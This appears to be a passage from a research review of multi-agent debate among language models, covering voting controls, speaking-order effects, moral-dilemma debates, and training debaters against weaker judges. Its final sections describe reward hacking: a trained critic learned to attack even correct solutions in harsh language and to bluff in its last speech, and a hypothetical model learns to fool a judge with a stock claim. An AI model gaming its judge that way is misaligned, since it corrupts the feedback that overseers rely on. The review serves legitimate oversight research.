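| Qwen3-4B | 52.8% → 52.9% | 54.2% → 57.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.2% → 53.6% | 56.7% → 61.6% |

Each figure is an average over four sets of mathematics problems. With ordinary training, discussion added almost nothing to the vote, as the theory predicts when criticism is useless. Debate training made discussion more useful, especially for the largest model. Regardless of training, further revisions helped at first and then hurt on three of the four sets.

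### Comparing debate with a vote

The vote on first answers in that table requires five responses, while the vote after a revision requires ten, and the agents also have to read one another's work. Part of the gain could therefore come from using more compute. A fair control uses the same amount of compute for independent samples, meaning separate answers from the same model with no discussion, and takes the most common answer.

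For three agents and three rounds, the control needs at least nine samples, because the debate contains nine speeches. If reading a token takes as much compute as writing one, a debate with 200-token speeches uses 7,200 tokens' worth of compute, enough for 36 samples if we ignore the question itself. The right number is between 9 and 36 and depends on how much less compute reading takes.

Whether debate beats a majority-vote control can depend on how many samples the vote uses. Suppose there are two possible answers and each sample is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote is then right 64.8% of the time with three samples and 73.3% with nine. A three-agent debate that reached 70% would beat the three-sample vote but not the nine-sample one. Samples from one model share many of their errors, so voting usually improves accuracy by less than this in practice.

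Liu and colleagues also published votes over larger numbers of samples, though not as a control for debate. For their debate-trained Qwen3-8B, a vote among 32 independent samples beat the five-agent debate on all three sets of competition problems for which they had both figures, by 93.6% to 88.0%, 43.4% to 37.9%, and 34.4% to 32.2%. The vote had more samples than the debate had responses, so the comparison may favor voting. A vote among ten to fifteen samples would have been more informative.

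In the legal study, the control was probably too weak. Nguyen and colleagues compared debate among three agents with a vote among three samples:

| Model | Vote among three samples | Debate until agreement | Debate, then a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.0% | 87.2% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.7% | 88.5% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.0% | 88.6% | 85.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.1% | 64.5% | 68.5% |

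Debate won with the first two models and lost with the others. The models ran at a temperature of 0.1, a setting that controls how much the output varies. At that level, three samples are likely to be nearly identical, so voting among them adds little. The debating agents had another source of variety because they were given different expert personas. Debate's gains with the first two models may therefore come partly from variety. Its losses with the last two are harder to excuse, since debate had the larger budget.

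Pulici and colleagues acknowledge that they have not compared their method with voting at equal inference compute, and can't yet claim that it beats a strong single model given the same compute.

Kaesberg and colleagues found that less contact between agents could help. In their usual setup, the first agent wrote a draft and the others mostly improved on it. When every agent wrote its own draft first, as in the procedure of Du and colleagues, accuracy on StrategyQA rose by a reported 3.3 points. It rose by 7.4 points when agents also stopped discussing and saw only one another's solutions from the previous round. Both changes made the answers more varied. Telling agents to be critical produced as much variety as the second change but raised accuracy by only 1.1 points, so variety alone doesn't explain the gains.

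### When to stop

Many experiments fix the number of rounds. Others stop when enough agents agree, or hold a vote and continue only if it is tied. Tillmann also describes systems in which an agent leaves once it has given the same answer twice.

In experiments by Kaesberg and colleagues, debates that ended by agreement took an average of 1.42 rounds, and those that ended by a vote took 3.38. Most of this difference arose because agents could not vote until they had talked for three rounds. Under approval voting, where an agent may vote for as many answers as it likes, 59% of debates reached no decision because the agents tended to approve of everything.

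Kaesberg and colleagues recommend having agents reach agreement on questions of knowledge, where agreement led by 2.8 points on average, and vote on questions of reasoning, where voting led by 13.2. The 13.2-point average is shaky. It combines leads of 13.1 points on a reading-comprehension set, 0.2 on StrategyQA and 26.4 on a set of murder mysteries. On the mysteries, the small Llama model had trouble following its instructions when it had to reach agreement. The larger Llama 3 70B did not, and with that model the large gain from voting disappeared.

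Nguyen and colleagues recommend stopping as soon as all agents agree. This would have preserved the correct answer about management costs, but it would not have helped in another of their debates, where all three agents misread an article in the first round and never questioned their reading. For mid-sized models, unanimous votes were right about 70% of the time and split votes 48%, on questions where random guessing gets 50%. Unanimity is therefore a reasonable signal to stop the debate, but it is not strong evidence that the answer is right. Nguyen and colleagues suggest sending split votes to a human expert.

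Stopping a debate when the agents agree can also distort the evidence about rounds. Agents take longer to agree on hard questions, so long debates would end in wrong answers more often even if discussion did no harm. To measure the effect of discussion, experimenters have to run debates on the same questions for different fixed numbers of rounds.

### Who speaks first

In their main experiment, Xu and colleagues tested speaking order with ten pairs of models on 798 multiple-choice questions. Each group had one strong agent and two copies of a weak one, and spoke for four rounds. The strong agent went either first or last:

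| | Strong agent first | Strong agent last |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the group | 68.8% | 66.4% |
| Strong agent's influence | 79.8% | 58.8% |

Influence is the share of questions on which the group chose the strong model's answer. It counts only questions on which the two models disagreed when asked alone and the group ended up with one of their answers. Alone, the strong models were right 62.3% of the time and the weak ones 41.3%, so the groups beat their best member in either order. Xu and colleagues did not compare the groups with repeated samples from the strong model.

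One question was about the standard sizes of machine keys, small metal parts that lock a wheel to a shaft. Asked alone, the strong model correctly said that the choice depends on the shaft's diameter. When it spoke after two weak agents who had both said that the choice depends on the key's thickness, it agreed with them without mentioning the shaft. When the experimenters prompted it to be disagreeable, it kept its correct answer, and both weak agents switched to that answer in the next round.

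Across all the questions, making the strong agent less agreeable when it spoke last raised accuracy by 1.6 points, recovering about two-thirds of the accuracy lost by not having it speak first. Also making the weak agents more agreeable gave the strong agent more influence but lowered accuracy from 68.1% to 67.2%, so the weak agents were probably contributing to accuracy. The design doesn't separate the effect of speaking last from the effect of being outnumbered, because the last speaker always followed two copies of the same weak model.

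When agents speak simultaneously, each agent still reads the answers in some order, and the last position seems to be the strongest. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, placed the correct answers at the end of the list and raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B by 22.8 points on each of two reasoning tasks. This is compatible with the advantage of speaking first in a sequential debate, where an early speech affects what the others write. In a simultaneous debate, the answers are already written, so their order affects only how agents read them.

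Putting the correct answer last requires already knowing it, so Zhang and colleagues tried putting the answer with the most support last. This gained 8.8 points with the same model on one of the tasks and 2.0 with GPT-4o-mini. But it amplifies whatever the majority believes, so it should lower accuracy when most agents are wrong. Shuffling the order, as experimenters do for judges, is safer.

### Rounds in judged debate

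Another round in judged debate is meant to inform the judge, whose time may be the main expense. If two debaters each write *L* tokens per round for *r* rounds, the judge reads 2*rL* tokens, so the reading grows only in proportion to the number of rounds. The later rounds made no measurable difference in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues or in the original experiments by Elasky and colleagues.

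Extra speeches may still hurt a weak judge. On the mathematics problems that Elasky and colleagues added later, the weakest judge did worse after a full debate than after a single critique, while the two stronger judges' scores changed little. The human judges in the study by Michael and colleagues sometimes stopped too soon, before anyone could object to a false claim.

All these debaters had finished training. A critic that is still being trained to win may discover false objections that the judge believes, and the proposer then needs another turn to answer them.

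## Testing on ethical questions

When a judge changes sides during a debate about ethics, the debaters may have taught the judge something or talked the judge into a mistake. On a mathematics problem, experimenters can tell which by comparing the verdict with the correct answer. But a question such as whether a teacher should ignore a struggling student's cheating has no agreed answer to compare the verdict with.

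Leaving ethical questions out of the experiments isn't a good solution, because people ask models for ethical advice and rate the answers. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) warn that poor feedback on subjective questions could make models sycophantic, telling people what they want to hear.

### What researchers measure instead

| Measure | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
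|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human verdicts | The system judges as a particular group of people does | Whether the group is right, and what to do if it is divided |
| Norms recorded for a culture | The system recognizes what people in a country generally accept | Whether the accepted practice is fair |
| Rubric scores | A grader finds the arguments clear, deep or well supported | Whether the conclusion is right |
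| Consistency | The order of speakers or the wording doesn't alter the verdict | Whether the stable verdict is right |
| Ethical cases that turn on a checkable fact | The judge learned the fact | How well the judge weighs values |

Checking for consistency is more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. A verdict that changes with the order of the speakers is unreliable, but a judge who gives the same verdict in either order may still be prejudiced.

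Ethical questions that depend on a fact come closest to having a known correct answer. For example, two members of a hospital committee may agree that a scarce drug should go to the patient it would help most, but disagree about who that is. Experimenters can hide the medical evidence from a judge and score the verdict against it, much as Rahman and colleagues did with contested claims about COVID-19. This works only if everyone accepts the principle, so it can't test a disagreement about the principle itself.

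### Assigning blame in everyday dilemmas

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, tested whether the format of a debate changes its outcome. They used dilemmas from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole" forum, where people describe a conflict in their lives and commenters blame the poster, the other side, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. From 3,272 posts, they selected the 1,000 on which commenters disagreed most. The study measures how the models' verdicts change, since matching the most popular verdict would mean little on such posts.

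GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated in pairs, without a judge. In each round, both models gave a verdict and explained it, either simultaneously or in turn (the round-robin format). Debates ended when the models agreed or after four rounds. The prompt told the models to look for the correct verdict and not to change their minds just to reach agreement.

The simultaneous debates went as follows:

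| Pair | Agreed in round one | Agreed later | Never agreed | Changed its first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 66.1% | 24.5% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | 38.5% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT and Gemini | 53.6% | 29.0% | 17.4% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

Each figure is a share of all 1,000 dilemmas. (The published shares for Claude and Gemini add up to 103%, so at least one of them is wrong.)

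Debates continued past the first round only if the models disagreed, which makes the differences larger than they look. Claude and GPT initially disagreed on 339 dilemmas, and Claude changed its verdict on 282 of these and GPT on 31. Against Gemini, GPT changed its verdict on six of 464 dilemmas.

GPT was also the most lenient model, clearing the poster in 79–85% of dilemmas in the first round, compared with 51–56% for the other two. Because it so rarely changed its verdict, most late agreements were on its initial verdict, including at least 214 of the 245 with Claude.

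In the round-robin format, GPT agreed with Claude in the first round nearly 90% of the time when Claude spoke first, compared with 66.1% when the two answered independently. When GPT spoke first, Claude agreed only about 40% of the time, so reading GPT's answer seems to have made Claude less likely to agree with it. Gemini, speaking second, agreed with either model about 90% of the time.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to separate these tendencies. It gives each possible verdict *v* a score, and a higher score makes the verdict more likely:

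score(*v*) = θ + φ + α·*s* + γ<sub>prev</sub>·*n*<sub>prev</sub> + γ<sub>within</sub>·*n*<sub>within</sub>

Here θ is the model's general tendency to give *v*, and φ reflects the dilemma. The value of *s* is 1 if the model gave *v* in the previous round and 0 otherwise, while *n*<sub>prev</sub> and *n*<sub>within</sub> count how often *v* has come up in previous rounds and earlier in the current one. The table shows how much α and γ<sub>within</sub> multiply the odds of a verdict:

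| Model | Gave the same verdict last round (α) | One earlier speaker in this round gave it (γ<sub>within</sub>) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 5.21 |

GPT tends to keep its own verdict once it has given one, and to follow a verdict that it reads before answering. For example, if GPT would normally give a verdict 20% of the time, it gives that verdict about 70% of the time after reading it from one earlier speaker in the round.

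Speaking order also mattered when all three models took part, although nearly every debate ended in agreement. When GPT spoke first and Claude last, the group cleared the poster of blame in over 70% of dilemmas. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

If the speaking order changes who gets the blame, the verdict depends on more than the dilemma and the arguments. Whoever sets up the debate influences the outcome, perhaps without realizing it, and a developer who trained a model on these verdicts would also be training it on the effects of the order. In a close case, both verdicts may be defensible, so a change doesn't prove that either is wrong, but it does make the models' agreement poor evidence for the verdict they reached. A sensible precaution is to run each dilemma in several orders and treat it as unresolved if the verdicts differ. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate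 only once, so a change on any single dilemma may be due to chance, but the overall shifts are too large for chance to explain.

The instructions for a debate can change a model's verdict before any discussion takes place. When Gemini judged the dilemmas alone, it found the poster not at fault in about 27% of them. In the first round of a simultaneous debate, before reading another model's answer, it did so in about 51%. GPT's and Claude's verdicts changed much less.

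The researchers also had another model label up to five values in each explanation, such as personal autonomy or empathy, and measured how much the two debaters' values overlapped. The overlap rose by 30–60% when debaters first disagreed and later agreed, and by 6–17% when they never agreed. The larger rise may mean that one model convinced the other with its reasons, but a model that adopts another's verdict may well copy the justification too.

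All three models changed their verdicts more often when the prompt gave agreement as much weight as correctness. The share of unresolved debates fell from 9.4% to 6.2% for Claude and GPT and from 17.4% to 7.3% for GPT and Gemini, but rose slightly, from 11.5% to 12.9%, for Claude and Gemini. Sachdeva and van Nuenen write that the new prompt did not produce more agreement, which fits their figures only for Claude and Gemini.

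### Arguing for and against the model's own view

The claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie is about debaters who don't believe what they are saying. Experiments with an answer key usually treat the debater defending the wrong answer as the liar, even though the model may think that answer is right. Carro and colleagues (2025) instead compared how well models argued for and against their own views.

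The team started with 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, and asked o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each question five times. A model's most frequent answer counted as its prior view. The team then reworded the questions and kept only the 145 on which every model gave a consistent answer. This filter made the prior views more credible but removed over half of the questions, probably including many of the hardest.

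Next, the models were given a description of a judge whose values conflicted with their prior view, and chose which side to defend. A model that put duty first, for example, might face a vindictive judge who approved of vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side that the judge would presumably favor, but rarely switched without a description. The described judge was fictional, and the actual judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was instructed to be objective.

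Each model took three turns per debate. All four were more persuasive when defending their prior view, which Carro and colleagues take as support for the claim about lying. But the judge, Haiku, may instead have favored the side it already agreed with. It usually chose the same side of a question regardless of which models were debating. In simultaneous debates, an average of 84.5% of its verdicts on a question went the same way, whereas coin tosses would give about 58%. If Haiku's views resembled those of the debaters, a model defending its own prior view was usually defending Haiku's as well. The team did not measure Haiku's prior views, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

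The team also had GPT-5-chat compare arguments that each model had written for both sides, without telling it which side the model preferred. It rated the arguments against a model's prior view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a position one doesn't hold may take more elaborate arguments, as lying does for people, though they note that this may not carry over to AI systems. The ratings conflict with the debate wins, which suggest that models argue better for their own views.

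Speaking order mattered here too. In sequential debates, the judge strongly favored the second speaker in five of the six pairings, even though the two models in each pairing took turns going second.

### Norms that have a known answer

Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, tested models on what people in a country consider acceptable, rather than on what is right. Their dataset has about 2,600 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. The model says whether the behavior in each story is acceptable in that country, or answers "neither" if the norm doesn't apply to the story. The labels come from a cultural guide based on community interviews.

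The prompt includes the relevant norm and a statement that the norm is always accurate, so the model mostly has to apply a given rule to a story. Gemma-2 27B, the strongest model in the study, scored 55.8% without the norm and 79.2% with it.

In each debate, two smaller models answered the question, commented on each other's answers and then gave their final answers. If they still disagreed, Gemma-2 27B read the exchange and decided. Across 21 pairs of models, accuracy averaged 76.3% after a debate, compared with about 67% for the same models alone. Settling disagreements at random would have lowered the average by 4.4 points, so the discussion and the judge contributed about equally to the gain.

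However, the judge here was stronger than the debaters, the reverse of the oversight problem, in which a weaker judge must supervise stronger models. In 19 of the 21 pairs, the debate was less accurate than the judge answering alone. The judge was more accurate still, at 80.1%, when it reviewed its own first answer.

Ki and colleagues also varied the number of rounds for one pair, Llama-3 8B and Gemma-2 9B:

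| Accuracy after | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 66.5% | 61.4% | 63.7% | 64.6% | 63.1% |
| Gemma-2 | 76.7% | 76.3% | 77.9% | 77.7% | 78.1% |
| Final decision | 79.7% | 79.3% | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.5% |

One round gave the best final accuracy, but the five results are within 1.2 points of one another, and with this many stories each has a standard error of about 0.8 points. The test therefore doesn't show that the extra rounds lowered accuracy, but they brought no visible benefit, which is a good reason not to run them. Llama-3 did get worse, mainly because it sometimes got stuck in loops during longer exchanges.

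The team also wanted the models to work equally well for different cultures. They divided accuracy for each of eight cultural groups by accuracy for English-speaking countries, where the models did best. The average ratio was 0.905 for single models without the norm, 0.960 with it, and 0.972 after debate. Stating the norm narrowed the gap much more than debate did. Even a ratio of 1 would not show whether the norms are fair, since the answer key marks an unjust custom as acceptable if local people accept it.

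*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) studies normative competence, the ability to work out a group's rules from how its members behave. It uses 48 invented rules with no moral content, such as writing more than 400 words or replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble." A model is unlikely to have learned such rules in training, and experimenters can easily check whether it follows them.

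Two established agents, both GPT-5-nano, followed one of the rules while debating difficult exam questions. A newcomer, Gemma-3 4B, could read their reasoning only if its own message followed the same rule. Otherwise, the established agents replied "No response." Discovering the rule therefore helped the newcomer answer the questions.

Newcomers given only a memory of the last ten debates largely failed to follow the rules and answered fewer than 30% of the exam questions correctly. Wynn and colleagues then added components that analyzed the established agents' messages and edited the newcomer's drafts. These additions helped, but the results varied widely with the type of rule and the model doing the editing.

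The researchers also gave the established agents habits that nobody enforced. In one case, the real rule was to include a certain symbol, but the agents also used a second symbol and the words "side" and "velmish." The newcomer's description of the rule included all four. Newcomers kept copying unnecessary habits even when the researchers penalized them for it. Similarly, a model could match people's moral verdicts by imitating them, without identifying which behavior they object to.

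### A rubric study in detail

Sarabamoun (2025), in *Ensemble Debates with Local Large Language Models for AI Alignment*, tested debate on 15 ethical and policy questions, such as whether a universal basic income is necessary to deal with unemployment caused by AI. One model argued for the proposition and another against it over two rounds, and a third picked the winner. The study covers 150 debates with five combinations of small open models. A grading model used a rubric to score argument quality, reasoning depth, coherence, attention to safety, and focus on AI alignment. Debates averaged 3.48 overall, compared with 3.13 for a single-model baseline.

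The paper's abstract gives a 7-point scale for these scores, while the main text gives a 10-point scale. On either scale, 3.48 is below the midpoint. Argument quality had the largest percentage gain (34.1%) but rose only from 1.21 to 1.63, so the grader still rated the arguments very poor.

It is also unclear what the spreads of the scores represent. The overall scores are 3.13 ± 1.09 and 3.48 ± 1.05. The table's caption calls the spreads 95% confidence intervals, but the text calls them standard deviations. If they are confidence intervals, chance could easily explain the difference of 0.35. Standard deviations are more plausible, but they don't fit some of the numbers. For example, the baseline's argument quality is 1.21 ± 1.38. If the lowest possible score is 1, scores with that average can't have a standard deviation above about 1.1 on a 7-point scale. On a 10-point scale, a standard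 deviation of 1.38 would require nearly every score to be 1 or 10. Perhaps the program recorded a zero when it couldn't read a grade.

The difference between debate and baseline may still be real. Debate scored higher in eight of the ten subject categories, and a rough significance test on the ten category differences gives *p* ≈ 0.03. But this doesn't show that debating caused the difference. Sarabamoun says little about how the baseline worked, and the rubric for reasoning depth gives credit for considering several perspectives. A debate does this automatically, but a single model may not unless someone asks it to argue both sides.

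The grader, DeepSeek-R1 14B, is also listed as one of the debaters. Models tend to favor their own writing, so it may have scored some debates too highly. Sarabamoun checked some of the grades by hand but does not report how often the human and model grades agreed. DeepSeek-R1 models usually write out long reasoning before they answer, so the 512-token limit on responses may have cut some off before the argument began.

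A repaired version of the study would need several changes:

1. The baseline should be a single model that argues both sides and can write as much as the debaters do in total.
2. The grader should come from a different model family and not know which method produced each text.
3. Several people should grade a sample independently, and the paper should report how often they agree with one another and with the grader.
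4. The paper should use one scale, say what the spreads mean, and report how many grades the program could not read.
5. The study should cover many more questions. If the benefit of debate varies between questions with a standard deviation of one point, an 80% chance of detecting an average gain of 0.35 requires about 64 questions.

These changes would make the comparison fair, but the rubric would still measure only the quality of the arguments. To find out whether debate informs a judge, experimenters could write two versions of each case that differ in one relevant fact. For the basic income question, a trial could show that the payments helped people find work in one version and discouraged them from working in the other. Only the debaters would see the result. After the debate, the judge would say what the trial found, which experimenters could mark as right or wrong, and then give a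 verdict on the policy. If judges correctly identify the result but reach the same verdict in both versions, they may think something else matters more. If they change their verdicts without correctly identifying the result, the debaters have probably persuaded them by other means.

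## Training debaters against a weaker judge

Experiments with prompted models measure how well a judge evaluates the arguments a model already tends to write. Training a model against the judge makes it more likely to write whatever the judge rewards, including arguments that exploit the judge's mistakes.

### Why prompted debates can't settle the question

An accurate judge can still be a poor source of rewards, because training can teach the model to exploit the judge's few errors. Suppose that in a prompted experiment, a model attempts 100 problems and gets 60 right. The judge accepts all 60 correct solutions and 4 of the 40 wrong ones, so 96% of its verdicts are correct. The four wrong solutions it accepts all claim to follow a standard textbook proof, and the judge accepts any solution that makes this claim. In training, the model is rewarded every time it makes the claim, so it learns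 to make it on every problem. The judge then accepts every solution, and its verdicts are right only as often as the model's answers are.

A trick like this may be easier to learn than mathematics. Kenton and colleagues repeated part of their 2026 training study with a fifth of the problems. A model rewarded for correct answers then received much less reward on new problems than on the ones it had practiced. The difference was smaller for a model rewarded by a judge. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses vary little between problems, while mathematical skills are more specific to each problem.

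Training also changes what counts as success. In prompted experiments, success mostly means that the judge reaches the right verdict. A trained model answers without debating, so success mainly means that its answer is right. In one of the 2026 experiments, the judge's verdicts got worse while the model's answers got better.

### The training loop

Recent training experiments use a game between two copies of one model, here called Alice and Bob:

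1. Alice writes a solution to a problem.
2. Bob reads it and writes a critique.
3. In some versions, Alice writes a rebuttal.
4. A weaker model, whose weights never change, reads the exchange and judges whether Alice's answer is right.
5. Alice receives a reward *r* between 0 and 1, and Bob receives 1 − *r*.
6. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that speeches with high rewards become more likely, and the game starts again with another problem.

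Researchers compare this with two other training runs. In one, the judge reads Alice's solution with no critic, which is probably what a developer would do without debate. The other has no judge and rewards Alice when her answer matches the answer key. Its accuracy is a rough upper limit, because the rewards contain none of the judge's errors. If debate works, its accuracy should end up above the first run's and close to the second's.

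The usual sign of judge hacking is that Alice's reward keeps rising while her accuracy falls. A critic can also hack the judge, and the judge then starts to reject correct solutions.

### Early training runs

Anthropic described an early attempt in a 2023 update. Two debaters based on Claude 2 each argued for one of the two possible answers to a QuALITY question about a story the judge couldn't see. Each debater wrote one speech without reading its opponent's. A debater's reward was the judge's score for its own answer minus the score for the other one.

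Anthropic trained the judge alongside the debaters, using the correct answers. On 500 questions kept out of training, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. Both figures cover the same range of debaters, so the gain came from training the judge. A judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. The debaters got better at winning, but their skill was not strongly linked to the judge's accuracy.

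*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) gave the first sign that training debaters could itself help. The experiment also used QuALITY questions with the story hidden from the judge. The debaters were copies of a small Llama 3 model. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the team had trained on people's verdicts in earlier debates, and it did not change while the debaters trained.

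The training method learns from pairs of speeches. At each turn, the model wrote two speeches for the same side, and the debate continued separately from each. A speech's reward was the judge's average confidence in that side at the end. If two speeches earned *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub>, the training target for preferring the first was

*P* = 1 / [1 + e<sup>−7(*r*<sub>1</sub> − *r*<sub>2</sub>)</sup>].

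For example, rewards of 0.7 and 0.6 give a target of 67%, while 0.9 and 0.5 give 94%. So the model learns more from a speech that clearly beats its alternative than from one that barely does.

Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 points. Arnesen and colleagues also trained consultants with assigned answers. After training, the judge believed them more often (50% of the time, up from 36%) but was no more accurate.

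To find out what the opponent contributed, the team tried three kinds of consultancy:

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants in separate conversations, with the results averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants side by side, who never see each other's speeches | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Refutation is central to the theory of debate, but it seems to have contributed little to debate's advantage over a single consultant. Seven points of the nine-point gap appeared even when neither side responded to the other, and debates with one speech per side did as well as those with two.

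The opponent may have mattered more during training. Trained debaters used 96% more quoted words than before training, while trained consultants used fewer quotations and mostly repeated them in their second speech. Arnesen and colleagues then used GPT-4o, which had played no part in training, as the judge. Debaters who won more often with the training judge also won more often with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. The consultants may have learned what worked on the training judge specifically.

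Both of these projects assigned the debaters their answers. A model that has to defend a wrong answer half the time can learn to argue better, but the experiment can't show whether it learns to answer correctly. In the 2026 studies, the model chooses its own answer.

### Selecting speeches instead of training

Best-of-N sampling, which generates several outputs and keeps the one the judge scores highest, is a cheaper way than a training run to see what the judge's rewards would encourage. Khan and colleagues had used it to make their debaters more persuasive. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used it to select both sides' speeches throughout a debate.

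For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which makes 50,000 possible debates. The main judge, Qwen3.6-35B, had to say in one word whether the solution was correct. Its score was the probability it gave to "yes" as against "no." The selection then worked backwards from the end of the debate:

1. For each critique, favor the rebuttals that leave the judge most confident in the solution.
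2. For each solution, favor the critiques that leave the judge least confident, taking the likely rebuttals into account.
3. Favor the solutions that keep the highest scores after those critiques.
4. Use the answer key to check how often the favored solutions are right.

For example, suppose the judge gives one program a score of 0.9 and another 0.7. The best critique of each lowers the first program's score to 0.2 and the second's to 0.6. Adding the critic therefore changes the selection from the first program to the second.

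The researchers could also control how hard each side tried to win. Picking the best of *n* random draws from a pool of *N* speeches selects the speech with rank *k* (where rank *N* is the best) with probability

(*k*/*N*)<sup>*n*</sup> − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above *k*, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below it. With 50 speeches and one draw, each speech has a 2% chance of being selected. With ten draws, the best speech is selected 18% of the time, and one of the top five is selected 65% of the time. The researchers could calculate results for any *n* from the same pool, without writing new speeches.

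For each question, the pool took about 52,500 calls to Claude, which cost roughly $500, and the judge cost about $3 more. The main experiment had only 28 questions, chosen because Claude usually got them wrong. They came from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems; ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles; and miniF2F, a set of mathematical theorems to prove in the computer language Lean.

The results depended on the task. On the programming problems, selecting solutions only for the judge's approval made accuracy fall as approval rose. Adding a critic stopped the fall, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On the puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic, and a rebuttal raised it more. On the Lean proofs, the critic made the judge harder to fool, but the rebuttal made accuracy fall again.

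Debates contain more text than lone solutions, so Arcadia Alignment also gave the proposer extra room to think, up to the length of the longest debate. Debate still did better on the programs and puzzles, but extra thinking was more useful on the proofs.

Surprisingly, using the best of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one made almost no difference to accuracy, and the same was true of rebuttals. This challenges the idea that debate works because two sides compete. In a follow-up analysis in the comments on the study, averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while looking for the most damaging critique added little, except on programs when there was also a rebuttal. The critic may therefore have helped mainly by having the judge evaluate each solution several more times.

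Arcadia Alignment does not consider the question settled. Selecting the most damaging critiques leaves fewer samples to average, which makes the estimates noisier and could hide a small benefit. Stronger critics might also help only after the proposer has learned to beat ordinary ones.

Better critics helped on half of the ten programming problems, usually because they could produce an input on which the program failed. One program had to compute the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a tree with *N* arms of length *M*. It used the formula *NM*(*NM* + *N* − 1), which Claude had guessed from one example. A weak critique tried *N* = 2 and *M* = 1, for which the formula gives 6, but miscalculated the true answer as 6 as well, and the judge gave the program a score of 0.59. When a strong critique tried the same case and claimed that the true answer was 4, the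 score fell to zero.

Arcadia Alignment counts this as a successful counterexample. The critique was right that the formula fails, but it gave the wrong number. The true answer is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach the end of one arm and then an average of four to reach the end of the other. Selecting critiques by the judge's reaction favors convincing calculations, and this one was selected despite being wrong.

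Best-of-N also differs from training in ways that could hide serious problems. It can only select from speeches the model already writes. A trick that appears in one speech out of 10,000 has about a 0.5% chance of appearing in a pool of 50, while training can make a rare behavior common by rewarding it repeatedly. Best-of-N handles each question separately, so a model can't carry a trick from one question to the next.

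Another practical limit of the experiment was that Claude wrote without private reasoning, so critics often raised false objections before finding a real one, which made the judge suspicious. The judges also gave one-word answers, unlike those in real training, although a judge that could reason gave similar results on the programs. Arcadia Alignment argues that a method that fails this test will probably fail in training, but that passing it doesn't guarantee success.

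### A critic that learned to bluff

Actual training produced more worrying critics. In 2026, Wells and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on competition mathematics, with Llama 3.1 8B as the weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues discuss this work alongside their own. One version of the game had a solution and a critique, and a longer version added a rebuttal and a final speech by the critic.

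Solutions became more accurate in every run. With the weak judge, accuracy after debate training was between the results of training with no critic and training on true answers, as debate's supporters would hope. But in the longer game, the judge's verdicts got much worse after the first 50 training steps, mostly because it rejected correct solutions.

The critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language, even correct ones. In the longer game, it also learned to first agree that the solution looked correct, then attack it in the last speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. With a judge as capable as the debaters, the critic developed similar habits, but more slowly and with less effect.

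Solutions improved even though the judge was rejecting good work, because the training algorithm compares each solution with other attempts at the same problem, so only the differences in reward matter. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, and later accepts 20% and 5%. It now rejects most correct solutions, but a correct solution still gets a higher reward on average than a wrong one. The model can keep learning from this difference until the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge rejects everything.

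The team ran each setup only once and spent more effort on the debate prompts than on those for the comparison without a critic. So these results are better evidence of how a critic can go wrong than of how much debate improves solutions.

### Training Gemini models to debate

Kenton and colleagues published the largest of these experiments in August 2026. The debaters were copies of a Gemini 2.5 Flash model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The debaters worked on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult contest for high school students. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. The debaters started slightly below this rate but passed it after a little training.

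The judge voted eight times on each solution, and Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favor. If she won six votes, she received 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. Alice's solution could be any length, but Bob's critique was limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and he lost reward for exceeding the limit. Both could reason privately before writing.

The team ran the training without a critic three times, the debate training four times and the training on true answers once. The table gives the highest accuracy on problems that were not used in training:

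| Training | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Kenton and colleagues summarize this as recovering 45% of the performance gap. The gap is the accuracy lost by using a judge instead of true answers, which is 77.30 − 72.63 = 4.67 points. Debate recovered 74.74 − 72.63 = 2.11 of those points, or 45%.

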